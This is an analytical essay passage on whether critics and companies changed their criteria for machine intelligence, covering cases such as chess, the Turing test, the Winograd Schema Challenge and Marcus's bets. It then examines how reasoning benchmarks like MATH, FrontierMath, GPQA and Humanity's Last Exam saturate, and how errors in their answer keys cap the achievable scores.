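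Subasioglu and Subasioglu offer testable conditions, such as whether a system can revise what it knows without retraining and whether it combines sight, sound and other senses in a single shared representation. Engineers could settle both by examining the system's design. However, Subasioglu and Subasioglu are defining humanlike intelligence, and they accept that a machine could reach human level by different means. They also leave open whether a system that met every condition would be truly intelligent. Their conditions therefore make the appeal to mechanism testable only as a claim about resemblance to people, which Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require.

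### A missing threshold for robustness

Robustness is the more promising criterion because it doesn't need a theory of mechanism. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus ask for robustness across environments, reliable generalisation under novelty and autonomous pursuit of goals, but they give no number for any of them. A model's score depends heavily on whether robustness means average accuracy across wordings or answering every wording correctly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time in any one wording, and its errors on different wordings are independent. It will answer all of ten wordings correctly only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). Wording confuses people too, so setting a fair threshold would also require testing them.

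Critics could fix this by naming the tasks, the variations and the human comparison in advance. ARC Prize did so for its hidden games when it set a human standard for the number of actions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain that models are inconsistent "outside curated evaluation settings", so they could object that games with fixed rules are still a curated test. But somebody has to choose the tasks and the scoring rule for any measurement, and if every such choice counts as curation, no measurement could show that a machine has become robust.

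In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends Marcus on a related point. He argues that scientists shouldn't commit permanently to a single benchmark for an empirical question, because they need more sensitive tests as they learn more. That is reasonable for someone studying how models work. Pinker also doesn't need a fixed standard for general intelligence, since he thinks the concept is meaningless, but people who say that machines have failed to meet a standard need a fixed one.

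Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a criterion that uses ordinary work instead of a benchmark. Fletcher and Khan describe it as an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would consider "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, to have arrived once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The criterion has a numerical threshold and is applied in the real world, but it wouldn't satisfy Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, because they object to defining AGI by economic value.

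### Why Kapoor and Narayanan reject the milestone

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus nevertheless use economic evidence. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. They find such figures hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The two may be compatible on Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since a very capable system can have small economic effects if firms are slow to use it.

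Srinivasa Ramanujan was already one of the most gifted mathematicians alive in 1912, but he had little effect on mathematics until G. H. Hardy answered his letter the next year. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan in AI Snake Oil, makes a similar distinction between what a machine can do and what effect it has. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither property.

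Kapoor and Narayanan's main reason is that adoption is slow. After engineers build a general-purpose technology, other people have to develop useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the law. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth lasted. They therefore expect that a company's announcement of AGI would not change what businesses or governments should do.

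Kapoor and Narayanan think definitions of AGI fail. OpenAI's charter defines it as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, but whether a system does that depends on the world as well as on the system. For example, no AI can replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on people, however good it is at medicine. Definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to check, and systems that meet definitions based on benchmarks may not be useful. The two conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, after seeing its effects.

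They also imagine a much better version of OpenAI's o3 that can find any web page and run any program. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. Such a system might meet some definitions of AGI while being unable to learn new skills from experience.

Kapoor has kept to this position in interviews. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Kapoor (2025) discussed the obstacles to adoption. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, as a technology whose effects unfold over decades. It is far too early to check that forecast. But Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that "we'll know it when we see it" would keep failing as a criterion, and that prediction has held up well. In September 2026, Greg Brockman admitted that the unmistakable moment OpenAI once expected had not come.

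Their claim that declaring AGI has no consequences for business was too strong when they made it. Fletcher and Khan describe how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made AGI a contractual threshold, so declaring it could change both companies' rights. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat notes that the companies restructured their partnership in April 2026. By September, Brockman could say that the contract no longer depended on AGI. This exception weakens the main argument only slightly, because the consequences came from a clause that the companies had written and could remove.

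A better objection is that some uses of AI require very little adoption. A hospital has to change its procedures before it can let an AI prescribe drugs, but a mathematician can use a new proof as soon as somebody has checked it. A criminal who wants help breaking into a computer doesn't need a retrained workforce or a change in the law. In such cases, better capabilities could have effects within days. These effects would hardly change economy-wide averages at first, so growth could be slow even if some capability thresholds matter.

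AI research is the most important case of this kind, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that recursive self-improvement might produce sudden changes, although they expect limits on computing, money and real-world data to slow it. They add in *AGI is not a milestone* that a system could meet definitions of AGI and still be far from improving itself. They want early warning systems for self-improvement, but such a system has to measure something, and one obvious candidate is how well models do AI research. Their exception therefore requires watching at least one capability for a threshold.

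## Did anyone's stated criterion change after it was met?

Accusations of moving the goalposts tend to treat everyone who doubted machines as one person. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how "we" raise the standard whenever AI meets it, citing chess and the Turing test among its examples. But the people who saw chess as a sign of intelligence in the 1950s were mostly not the same people who were unimpressed by GPT-4.5 in 2025. Checking the charge requires finding someone who named a criterion and seeing what they said after a machine met it.

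### A strict test

Someone has moved the goalposts in the full sense if four things are true:

1. A person or organisation said what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent.
2. They said it before any machine could do it.
3. A machine then did it.
4. They replaced the criterion, for a reason they had not given before.

Replacing a badly built test doesn't change the criterion it was meant to check. Suppose a driving instructor says that a pupil who can reverse into a certain bay knows how to park, and the pupil learns to stop when the wing mirror lines up with a drainpipe. If the instructor then chooses a bay with no drainpipe, she is still checking whether the pupil can park. Most of ARC Prize's changes to its tests were of this kind.

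A disagreement between two people can also look like a change of mind. If one driving instructor cares about parking and another about motorways, the second may tell a pupil who parks well that it isn't enough, but neither has changed her standard. Someone who says that an intelligent machine must be able to play chess can also deny that a particular chess machine is intelligent without changing her criterion.

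The fourth condition may be too harsh, because people sometimes hold a criterion without noticing. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* gives the example of a student with several text-only friendships. Comparing these friendships with chatbots made the student realise that online friends expect to meet if one of them travels near the other. The student had never stated this expectation before, but hadn't made it up to exclude chatbots.

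The essay applies a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to such cases. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also revised their theory, adding extra circles to the planets' paths, but these revisions only accounted for observations they already had. By this standard, a critic who gives a new reason after a criterion is met deserves to be heard if the reason comes with a new prediction that could prove the critic wrong.

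### Chess

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. That took four decades, and Newell and Shaw died before it happened.

In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story published in The Spokesman-Review that month, Simon said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. He admitted he hadn't expected brute force to matter so much, but pointed out that the program also discarded useless moves, as people do.

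Kasparov lost the May 1997 rematch against Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata argued that Deep Blue had improved since the first match mostly because of better chess knowledge. IBM had also doubled the machine's speed, but looking one move further ahead, counting each player's moves separately, multiplies the number of positions by four or five. Doubling the speed therefore adds only about half a move of look-ahead (log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5). The grandmasters who watched had seen a much bigger improvement than half a move would produce.

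Simon therefore stood by his verdict after Deep Blue won, although he came to think less of chess. He and Munakata put it near the top of the middle level on a three-level scale of difficulty, and wrote that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings. That places chess well below the core of human intellectual endeavour, but he never used this lower ranking to deny that Deep Blue was thinking.

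The case of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is harder to judge. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a speculation from Hofstadter's 1979 book that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. Any program that could beat everyone, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

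In the February 1996 story, Hofstadter said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This reason was new, and he gave it just when he needed one. But Kasparov had won the match, and Deep Blue did not beat him in one until fifteen months later, so Hofstadter gave up his criterion before a machine had met it. He also said openly that he had been wrong.

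Davis noted that Deep Blue couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, a question a child can work out soon after learning how a bishop moves. Hofstadter's 1979 prediction failed because chess turned out to be separable from everything else he associated with it.

Hofstadter went on to name music and literature as things that need more than calculation. His 1979 book had already said that a program would need emotions as complex as ours to write beautiful music, so he didn't invent that standard to replace chess. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) quotes a profile in which he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but adds, "so what?", because he wanted to know how people think. Ten years later, in an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat among the "unreachable goals"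 that had been reached and said that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people. That view makes it unlikely that he only wanted to protect human uniqueness.

Other people did hurry to play down Deep Blue's 1997 win. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) complained of people "rushing to assure us" that the machine wasn't intelligent. He made the same comparison as Hofstadter but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings.

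But the people he complained about may not have changed their minds. The philosopher John Searle, who called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" in 1996, had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the logician Selmer Bringsjord proposed creativity as the proper test in 1998. The timing, so soon after the match, is suspicious, but he changed his criterion only if he had previously accepted chess as the test.

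Many researchers had dropped chess as a criterion some twenty years before a machine met it. The historian Thomas Haigh says in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that by the 1970s it was clear that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. So the field as a whole did change its criterion, because of what researchers had learned from building the programs.

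### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. His criterion was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the original game.

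People often quote a different figure from the same paper. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast and not part of the criterion.

Turing meant the imitation game as a sufficient but not necessary sign of thinking. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly, but said this need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. He died in 1954, so other people made any later changes to the standard.

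Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the best-known pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. There were two groups of interrogators, UC San Diego undergraduates and paid online participants. The systems were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check whether the interrogators were paying attention.

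When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. They were right only 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent in Turing's forecast. The experiment left out Turing's man-and-woman comparison, but the machine would fall short of that standard only if interrogators did much worse than chance at telling the man from the woman. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* adds that the researchers ran a version with 15-minute conversations.

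In the same release, Benjamin Bergen says that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He and Cameron Jones had said much the same before any model passed, so this is less clearly a case of moving the goalposts than it seems on its own. In a 2023 experiment, their best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7 percent of games, against 66 percent for people, and they concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense wasn't enough to pass. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, again found that style and social manner mattered more than traditional notions of intelligence.

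The 2025 data support them. Without the instruction to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of the time. The model had the same knowledge either way, so a test of intelligence shouldn't have given it half the score. One could reply that an intelligent player would have worked out how to seem human without being told, and Bergen grants that the models may lack this ability. Even so, a few lines of instruction made more difference than one would expect if the game mainly measured thinking.

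In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) registered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail a Turing test in Finnish. After it passed, they recast the test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a social group. Sociologists had already used imitation games that way for two decades, and Segersven had run one among rock climbers, so this is less clearly a changed criterion than it first appears. The pass was also weak. At the end of 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is too few people to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine. The judges relied most on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them because the model wrote it well.

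Most other objections to the Turing test are older than the models that pass it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces six common ones, such as that people are easily fooled, largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. Gonçalves thinks they are unfair to Turing, and he may be right, but a critic who repeats an objection from the 1960s hasn't changed the criterion in response to GPT-4.5.

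Turing's other forecast did fail. He expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. People find such questions easy because they know about trophies and suitcases. The two sentences are nearly identical, so a program that only counts which words occur together should do little better than guess.

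Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the idea in full in 2012. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense. They preferred a weaker claim, that it was very probably behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person. They said they trusted the test because access to a large body of text shouldn't help much.

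In the first competition, in 2016, the best program got 58 percent of the questions right. Three years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI further trained a language model, which had already learned from a huge amount of text, on about 44,000 puzzles in the same style. It scored 90 percent on the original questions, close to what people score.

Davis and Morgenstern then wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) with Marcus and two others. They conceded that machines had beaten the test, but denied that the winning systems had human common sense. So two of the three people who had said what passing the test would show withdrew that claim after machines passed it.

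Their reason wasn't entirely new. The 2012 paper called for questions that couldn't be answered from patterns in text, but the questions turned out not to meet that requirement. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues found evidence of this when they gave credit only if a model solved both sentences of a pair, and scores fell considerably. A model that understands why the trophy is too big should also understand why the suitcase is too small. The standard therefore seems to have stayed the same, and the challenge seems to have been a poor test of it.

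But it doesn't clear Davis and Morgenstern completely. They had offered the puzzles as a test that shortcuts couldn't beat, and the strict test for moved goalposts is about what people commit themselves to. The complaint about special training is also no longer a good reason to deny that current models have common sense, because in 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on a harder set of such puzzles after seeing only five examples.

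### Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus has named his criteria in advance more often than most critics. In the New Yorker in 2014, he proposed that a machine should be able to watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a bet on five tasks he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them. If it managed only one or two, he wrote, nobody could say it had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

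In December 2024 Marcus agreed on a longer list with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, of ten tasks to be met by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, the two treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the list when he answered Jensen Huang in September 2026.

| Task | 2022 list | 2024 list | Can AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
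| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters' motives | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Do the same for a new novel | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, not reliably |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No | Not shown |
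| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Yes | In part |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | No | Yes | Usually, not reliably |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Usually, not reliably |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little human help | No | Yes | Not shown |
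| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little human help | No | Yes | Not shown |

These scores are judgements, some easier to defend than others. The evidence on proofs is good, because OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, although "any published proof" includes many badly written ones. Astra learned nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but those use small grids with no time pressure, and many video games require quick reactions in three dimensions. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a first-rank discovery, but whether it counts depends on whether mathematics is a science for the purposes of the bet and on how much people helped.

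On a lenient reading, AI has done three of the five tasks from 2022: the film, the novel and the proofs. Marcus would then lose on his original terms, three years early. On the 2024 list, an equally lenient judge would pass AI on eight tasks at most, and only by ignoring the word "reliably", while a strict judge might pass it on one or two.

The second list is clearly harder. The threshold rose from three tasks in five to eight in ten, and three of the new tasks need prize-winning work. The other seven aren't enough to pass, so a system needs at least one achievement that hardly any person could match, which is an odd requirement for human-level intelligence. But in December 2024 no model could do three of the original five, so Marcus raised his standard before any had met it. If he accepts that AI has done three of the five and still points only to the longer list, it will be fair to accuse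 him of moving the goalposts.

The dates contradict Forrester's charge that Marcus moved the goalposts. Marcus's list with Brundage came out in 2024, the ten-ability definition he co-wrote came out in 2025, and no system is known to have met the definition. It is confusing that Marcus holds two standards at once, but he didn't adopt the second to avoid being held to the first.

### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

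In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that companies harm the subject when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

The timing of the claim that understanding was always the goal looks suspicious, because mathematicians have long honoured people for solving famous problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven of them, which seems odd if the goal was understanding.

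The argument is much older than the AI results. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made it in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He wrote that mathematicians were not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs", and that they succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Two mathematicians had proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

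He had also seen the harm early in his career, when he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians left the field because they thought he would leave them little to prove. He concluded that he should have done more to help others understand his methods. The medallists fear something similar from AI companies.

Thurston's essay shows that the 25 didn't invent their reason after machines succeeded, though it can't show what each of them believed before 2026. They were also answering a different question, what mathematics is for, and someone can agree with them and still think a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is extremely intelligent.

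### Companies that changed their own definitions

Goalposts can also move towards the ball. A company does this if it announces AGI after swapping its stated criterion for an easier one.

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI by economically valuable work since 2018, but the company's agreements with Microsoft used other standards. Kahn recounts that the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's models until AGI was reached, and reportedly let OpenAI's nonprofit board decide when that had happened. In 2023, according to a report in The Information, the companies agreed to define AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was still far from that figure in 2025, when it reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue and burned through $8 billion in cash.

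OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again on 28 October 2025. As Scientific American reported, an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to later models through 2032 whatever the panel decided. After a further restructuring in April 2026, the contract no longer depended on AGI.

The $100 billion clause determined who would own what, and nobody seriously proposed it as a theory of intelligence, so dropping it isn't evidence of bad faith about what AGI means. But the changes removed every outside check. In 2025 OpenAI would have had to persuade a panel that it had reached AGI, while a year later its president could simply say that he personally thought it had.

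The charter is the better standard for judging OpenAI because the company chose and published it. The AGI Society lists scores for Astra that include 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These scores are impressive, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, much of which isn't done at a computer. According to the AGI Society, Greg Brockman specified no definition, test or threshold when he declared AGI, so he neither showed that Astra met the charter's standard nor replaced that standard.

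Jensen Huang has changed definitions more freely. At a New York Times conference in November 2023, he described AGI as software that could do about as well as a normal person on a wide range of intelligence tests, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 he declared that AGI had been achieved, but he was using a different standard, suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, of an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang added that Fridman "didn't say forever", so the company need not stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

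According to TechSpot (2026), Huang called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call about the quarter that ended in August. In September he announced that AGI had arrived, without giving a standard. He had little need to keep changing his position, because by 2026 AI models did as well as ordinary people on most written tests. He could have kept his 2023 definition and made a reasonable case that his forecast had come true early.

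### How the public reacts

The AI effect is supposed to be a widespread habit, so we can't tell whether it exists from the record of a few prominent people. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for it in the general public in *The AI Effect*, a 2023 paper in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology. They first sorted human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using language and recognising faces, and those that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or being moral. Some participants then read about advances in AI, while others read about something unrelated, such as the abilities of trees. Afterwards, everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

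The participants who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the comparison group did. Because the reading was assigned at random, it probably caused the difference. This result is better evidence for the AI effect than anecdotes about critics.

Santoro and Monin's study does not directly test whether people move the goalposts. It measured what people think is essential to being human, and someone can decide that humour matters more to humanity without deciding that a chess program is less intelligent. The participants also had not committed to a criterion beforehand. A closer test would have people write down what would convince them that a machine was intelligent, show them months later that a machine had done it, and let them revise their answer.

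### The verdicts

None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions, though the Winograd Schema Challenge comes closest. The least defensible changes are those that made it easier to declare that AGI had been achieved.

| Case | Criterion stated beforehand | Had a machine met it? | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess | A successful chess machine reaches the core of human thought (1958) | Yes, 1997 | He still called it thinking, but ranked chess lower | Mostly kept |
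| Hofstadter on chess | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone (1979) | Not yet, when he dropped it in 1996 | He said he had been wrong | Changed early and openly |
| Turing test | Interrogators err as often as in the man-and-woman game (1950) | Yes, 2025 | Jones and Bergen say it measures humanlikeness, as their 2023 results had suggested | Not moved by Turing or by them |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Passing very probably shows thinking, or behaviour like it (2012) | Yes, 2019 | Two of the three proposers denied that the winners had common sense | Partly moved; mainly a bad test |
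| Marcus's lists | Three tasks of five (2022), then eight of ten (2024) | Arguably the first, by late 2026 | He raised the standard before AI reached it | Not yet moved |
| Fields medallists | No criterion for machine intelligence | Does not apply | They repeated an argument Thurston made in 1994 | Not moved |
| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most valuable work (2018) | Not shown | Its president declared AGI without specifying a definition | Not replaced, but not applied either |
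| Huang | Matching normal people on many tests (2023) | Arguably, by 2026 | He accepted a $1 billion company as the standard, then gave none | Changed repeatedly, without a reason |
| The public | None | Does not apply | Reading about AI raised the value people put on distinctively human traits | A related tendency, not a moved criterion |

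## How reasoning benchmarks fill up and are replaced

The Winograd Schema Challenge lasted eight years before the top scores bunched up near the maximum. Most of the best-known reasoning benchmarks since then have lasted 1.5 to 3.5 years, after which researchers wrote harder ones. Good tests would be replaced this quickly if models improved at a steady pace, although such fast turnover looks suspicious.

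### Why steady improvement fills up a test

Psychologists often model a test question with a logistic curve. A test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the gap is −2, the test-taker gets about 12 percent of such questions right. At 0 the share is 50 percent, at 2 it is 88 percent and at 4 it is 98 percent.

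Suppose a model starts at −2 and gains two units of ability every year. Its score rises by 38 points in the first year, 38 in the second and 10 in the third, and after that it can rise by at most 2 more. The model is still improving at the same rate, but anyone who looks only at the score will think that progress has stalled. A test that is far too hard also hides progress, because large gains in ability barely raise the score above zero.

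A question is therefore most useful for comparing models when its difficulty is close to their ability. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model on this idea in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. As AI models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few people can write questions that hard, so each replacement costs more than the last. They assume that the cost rises faster and faster, which is plausible because far fewer people can write a problem that takes a professional mathematician all day than can write a sum for a ten-year-old.

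Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling, the score a system would get by answering every question correctly. If 10 percent of the official answers are wrong, the ceiling is 90 percent. A model with a gap of 4 then scores about 88 percent, the same as a model with a gap of 2 on a test without errors. A model can score above the ceiling only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, so a score well above it suggests that the model had access to the key.

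### Two lines of tests

Most tests that developers have used to show reasoning belong to one of two series, one in mathematics and one in academic knowledge.

| Test | Launched | Best early score | Near its ceiling | Latest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | September 2024 (o1, 95% on a subset) | Leading developers rarely report it |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | About 55% | March 2023 (GPT-4, 92%) | Leading developers rarely report it |
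| AIME | A yearly school contest | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024) | August 2025 (GPT-5, 95%) | 100% (GPT-5.2) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Under 2% | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 98% on the hardest tier |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | Not yet | 3% |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra, 90%) | Above 90% |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | Winter 2025 | 96% on the Diamond subset |
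| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 8% | Not yet | 65%, with tools |

### From school sums to open problems

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI made GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, to "diagnose the failures of current models". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had released MATH, a much harder set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, seven months earlier. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that MATH was too difficult to measure progress with the models of the day, so they made an easier test.

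Hendrycks and colleagues made the bolder claim that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason was arguably such an advance, and with it OpenAI's o1 scored 95 percent. But GPT-4o had already scored 60 percent without it, so older methods had achieved more than the claim suggested.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a three-hour contest that helps select the US olympiad team. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to mark and hard to guess. The organisers write new papers each year, so a model can't have seen the latest questions if its training ended before the contest. This prevents contamination, but models can still saturate the benchmark by scoring near the maximum. With only 30 questions a year, one lucky answer raises a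 score by more than three percentage points.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath with hundreds of unpublished problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In its paper, Epoch AI said the first scores revealed "a vast gap" between AI and the mathematical community. Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". GPT-6 Astra nearly cleared the test 22 months after the launch. It scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 private problems, on Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI added in 2025.

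Earlier FrontierMath scores were misleading because many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 percent on Tier 4. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If those flags were right, the highest achievable score was about two-thirds, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent was about three-quarters of that.

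Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June. Scores then rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent on Tier 4. Part of the apparent rise from 38 to 88 percent therefore came from correcting the test.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and their solutions, which is an obvious reason to distrust its models' scores. If access had helped, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the ones Epoch AI had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that access inflated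 the scores, though this comparison could have missed a small advantage.

The latest mathematics benchmarks use problems that nobody had solved when the test came out. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose because he considered them both important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

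These problems largely remove the concern about contamination, at least until their solutions enter training data. But the test measures more than mathematical insight, because a model could find a proof and still run out of money before it finished writing it in Lean. Translating one 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

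Hendrycks and colleagues also made MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. They said it measured "how well text models can learn and apply knowledge encountered during pretraining", so it was mainly a test of knowledge, although companies later presented it as a test of reasoning too. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5 percent of its questions contain an error. That puts the ceiling at around 94 percent and helps explain why scores have risen so little since they passed 90 percent.

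GPQA was designed to study how people could supervise an AI whose answers they couldn't check themselves. This required questions that experts could answer but other clever people couldn't, even with the internet. Experts in the right field got 65 percent of the biology, physics and chemistry questions right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 percent after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access. Companies then adopted the test as a measure of how intelligent their models were. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, credits the test's two-year life to the laborious checking of its questions.

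Humanity's Last Exam, which was originally going to be called Humanity's Last Stand, describes itself as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". It is the only older test in OpenAI's launch table for Astra on which no model scores near the maximum. The best score is 65.0 percent, by Claude Fable 5.1. The table also includes a newer test called Agents' Last Exam.

Nobody knows how much higher models can score on Humanity's Last Exam, because some of its official answers may be wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Those subjects make up roughly 18 percent of the exam. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 95 percent if all the other official answers are right, but only about 71 percent if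 the other subjects have the same error rate. The best models are already close to 71 percent.

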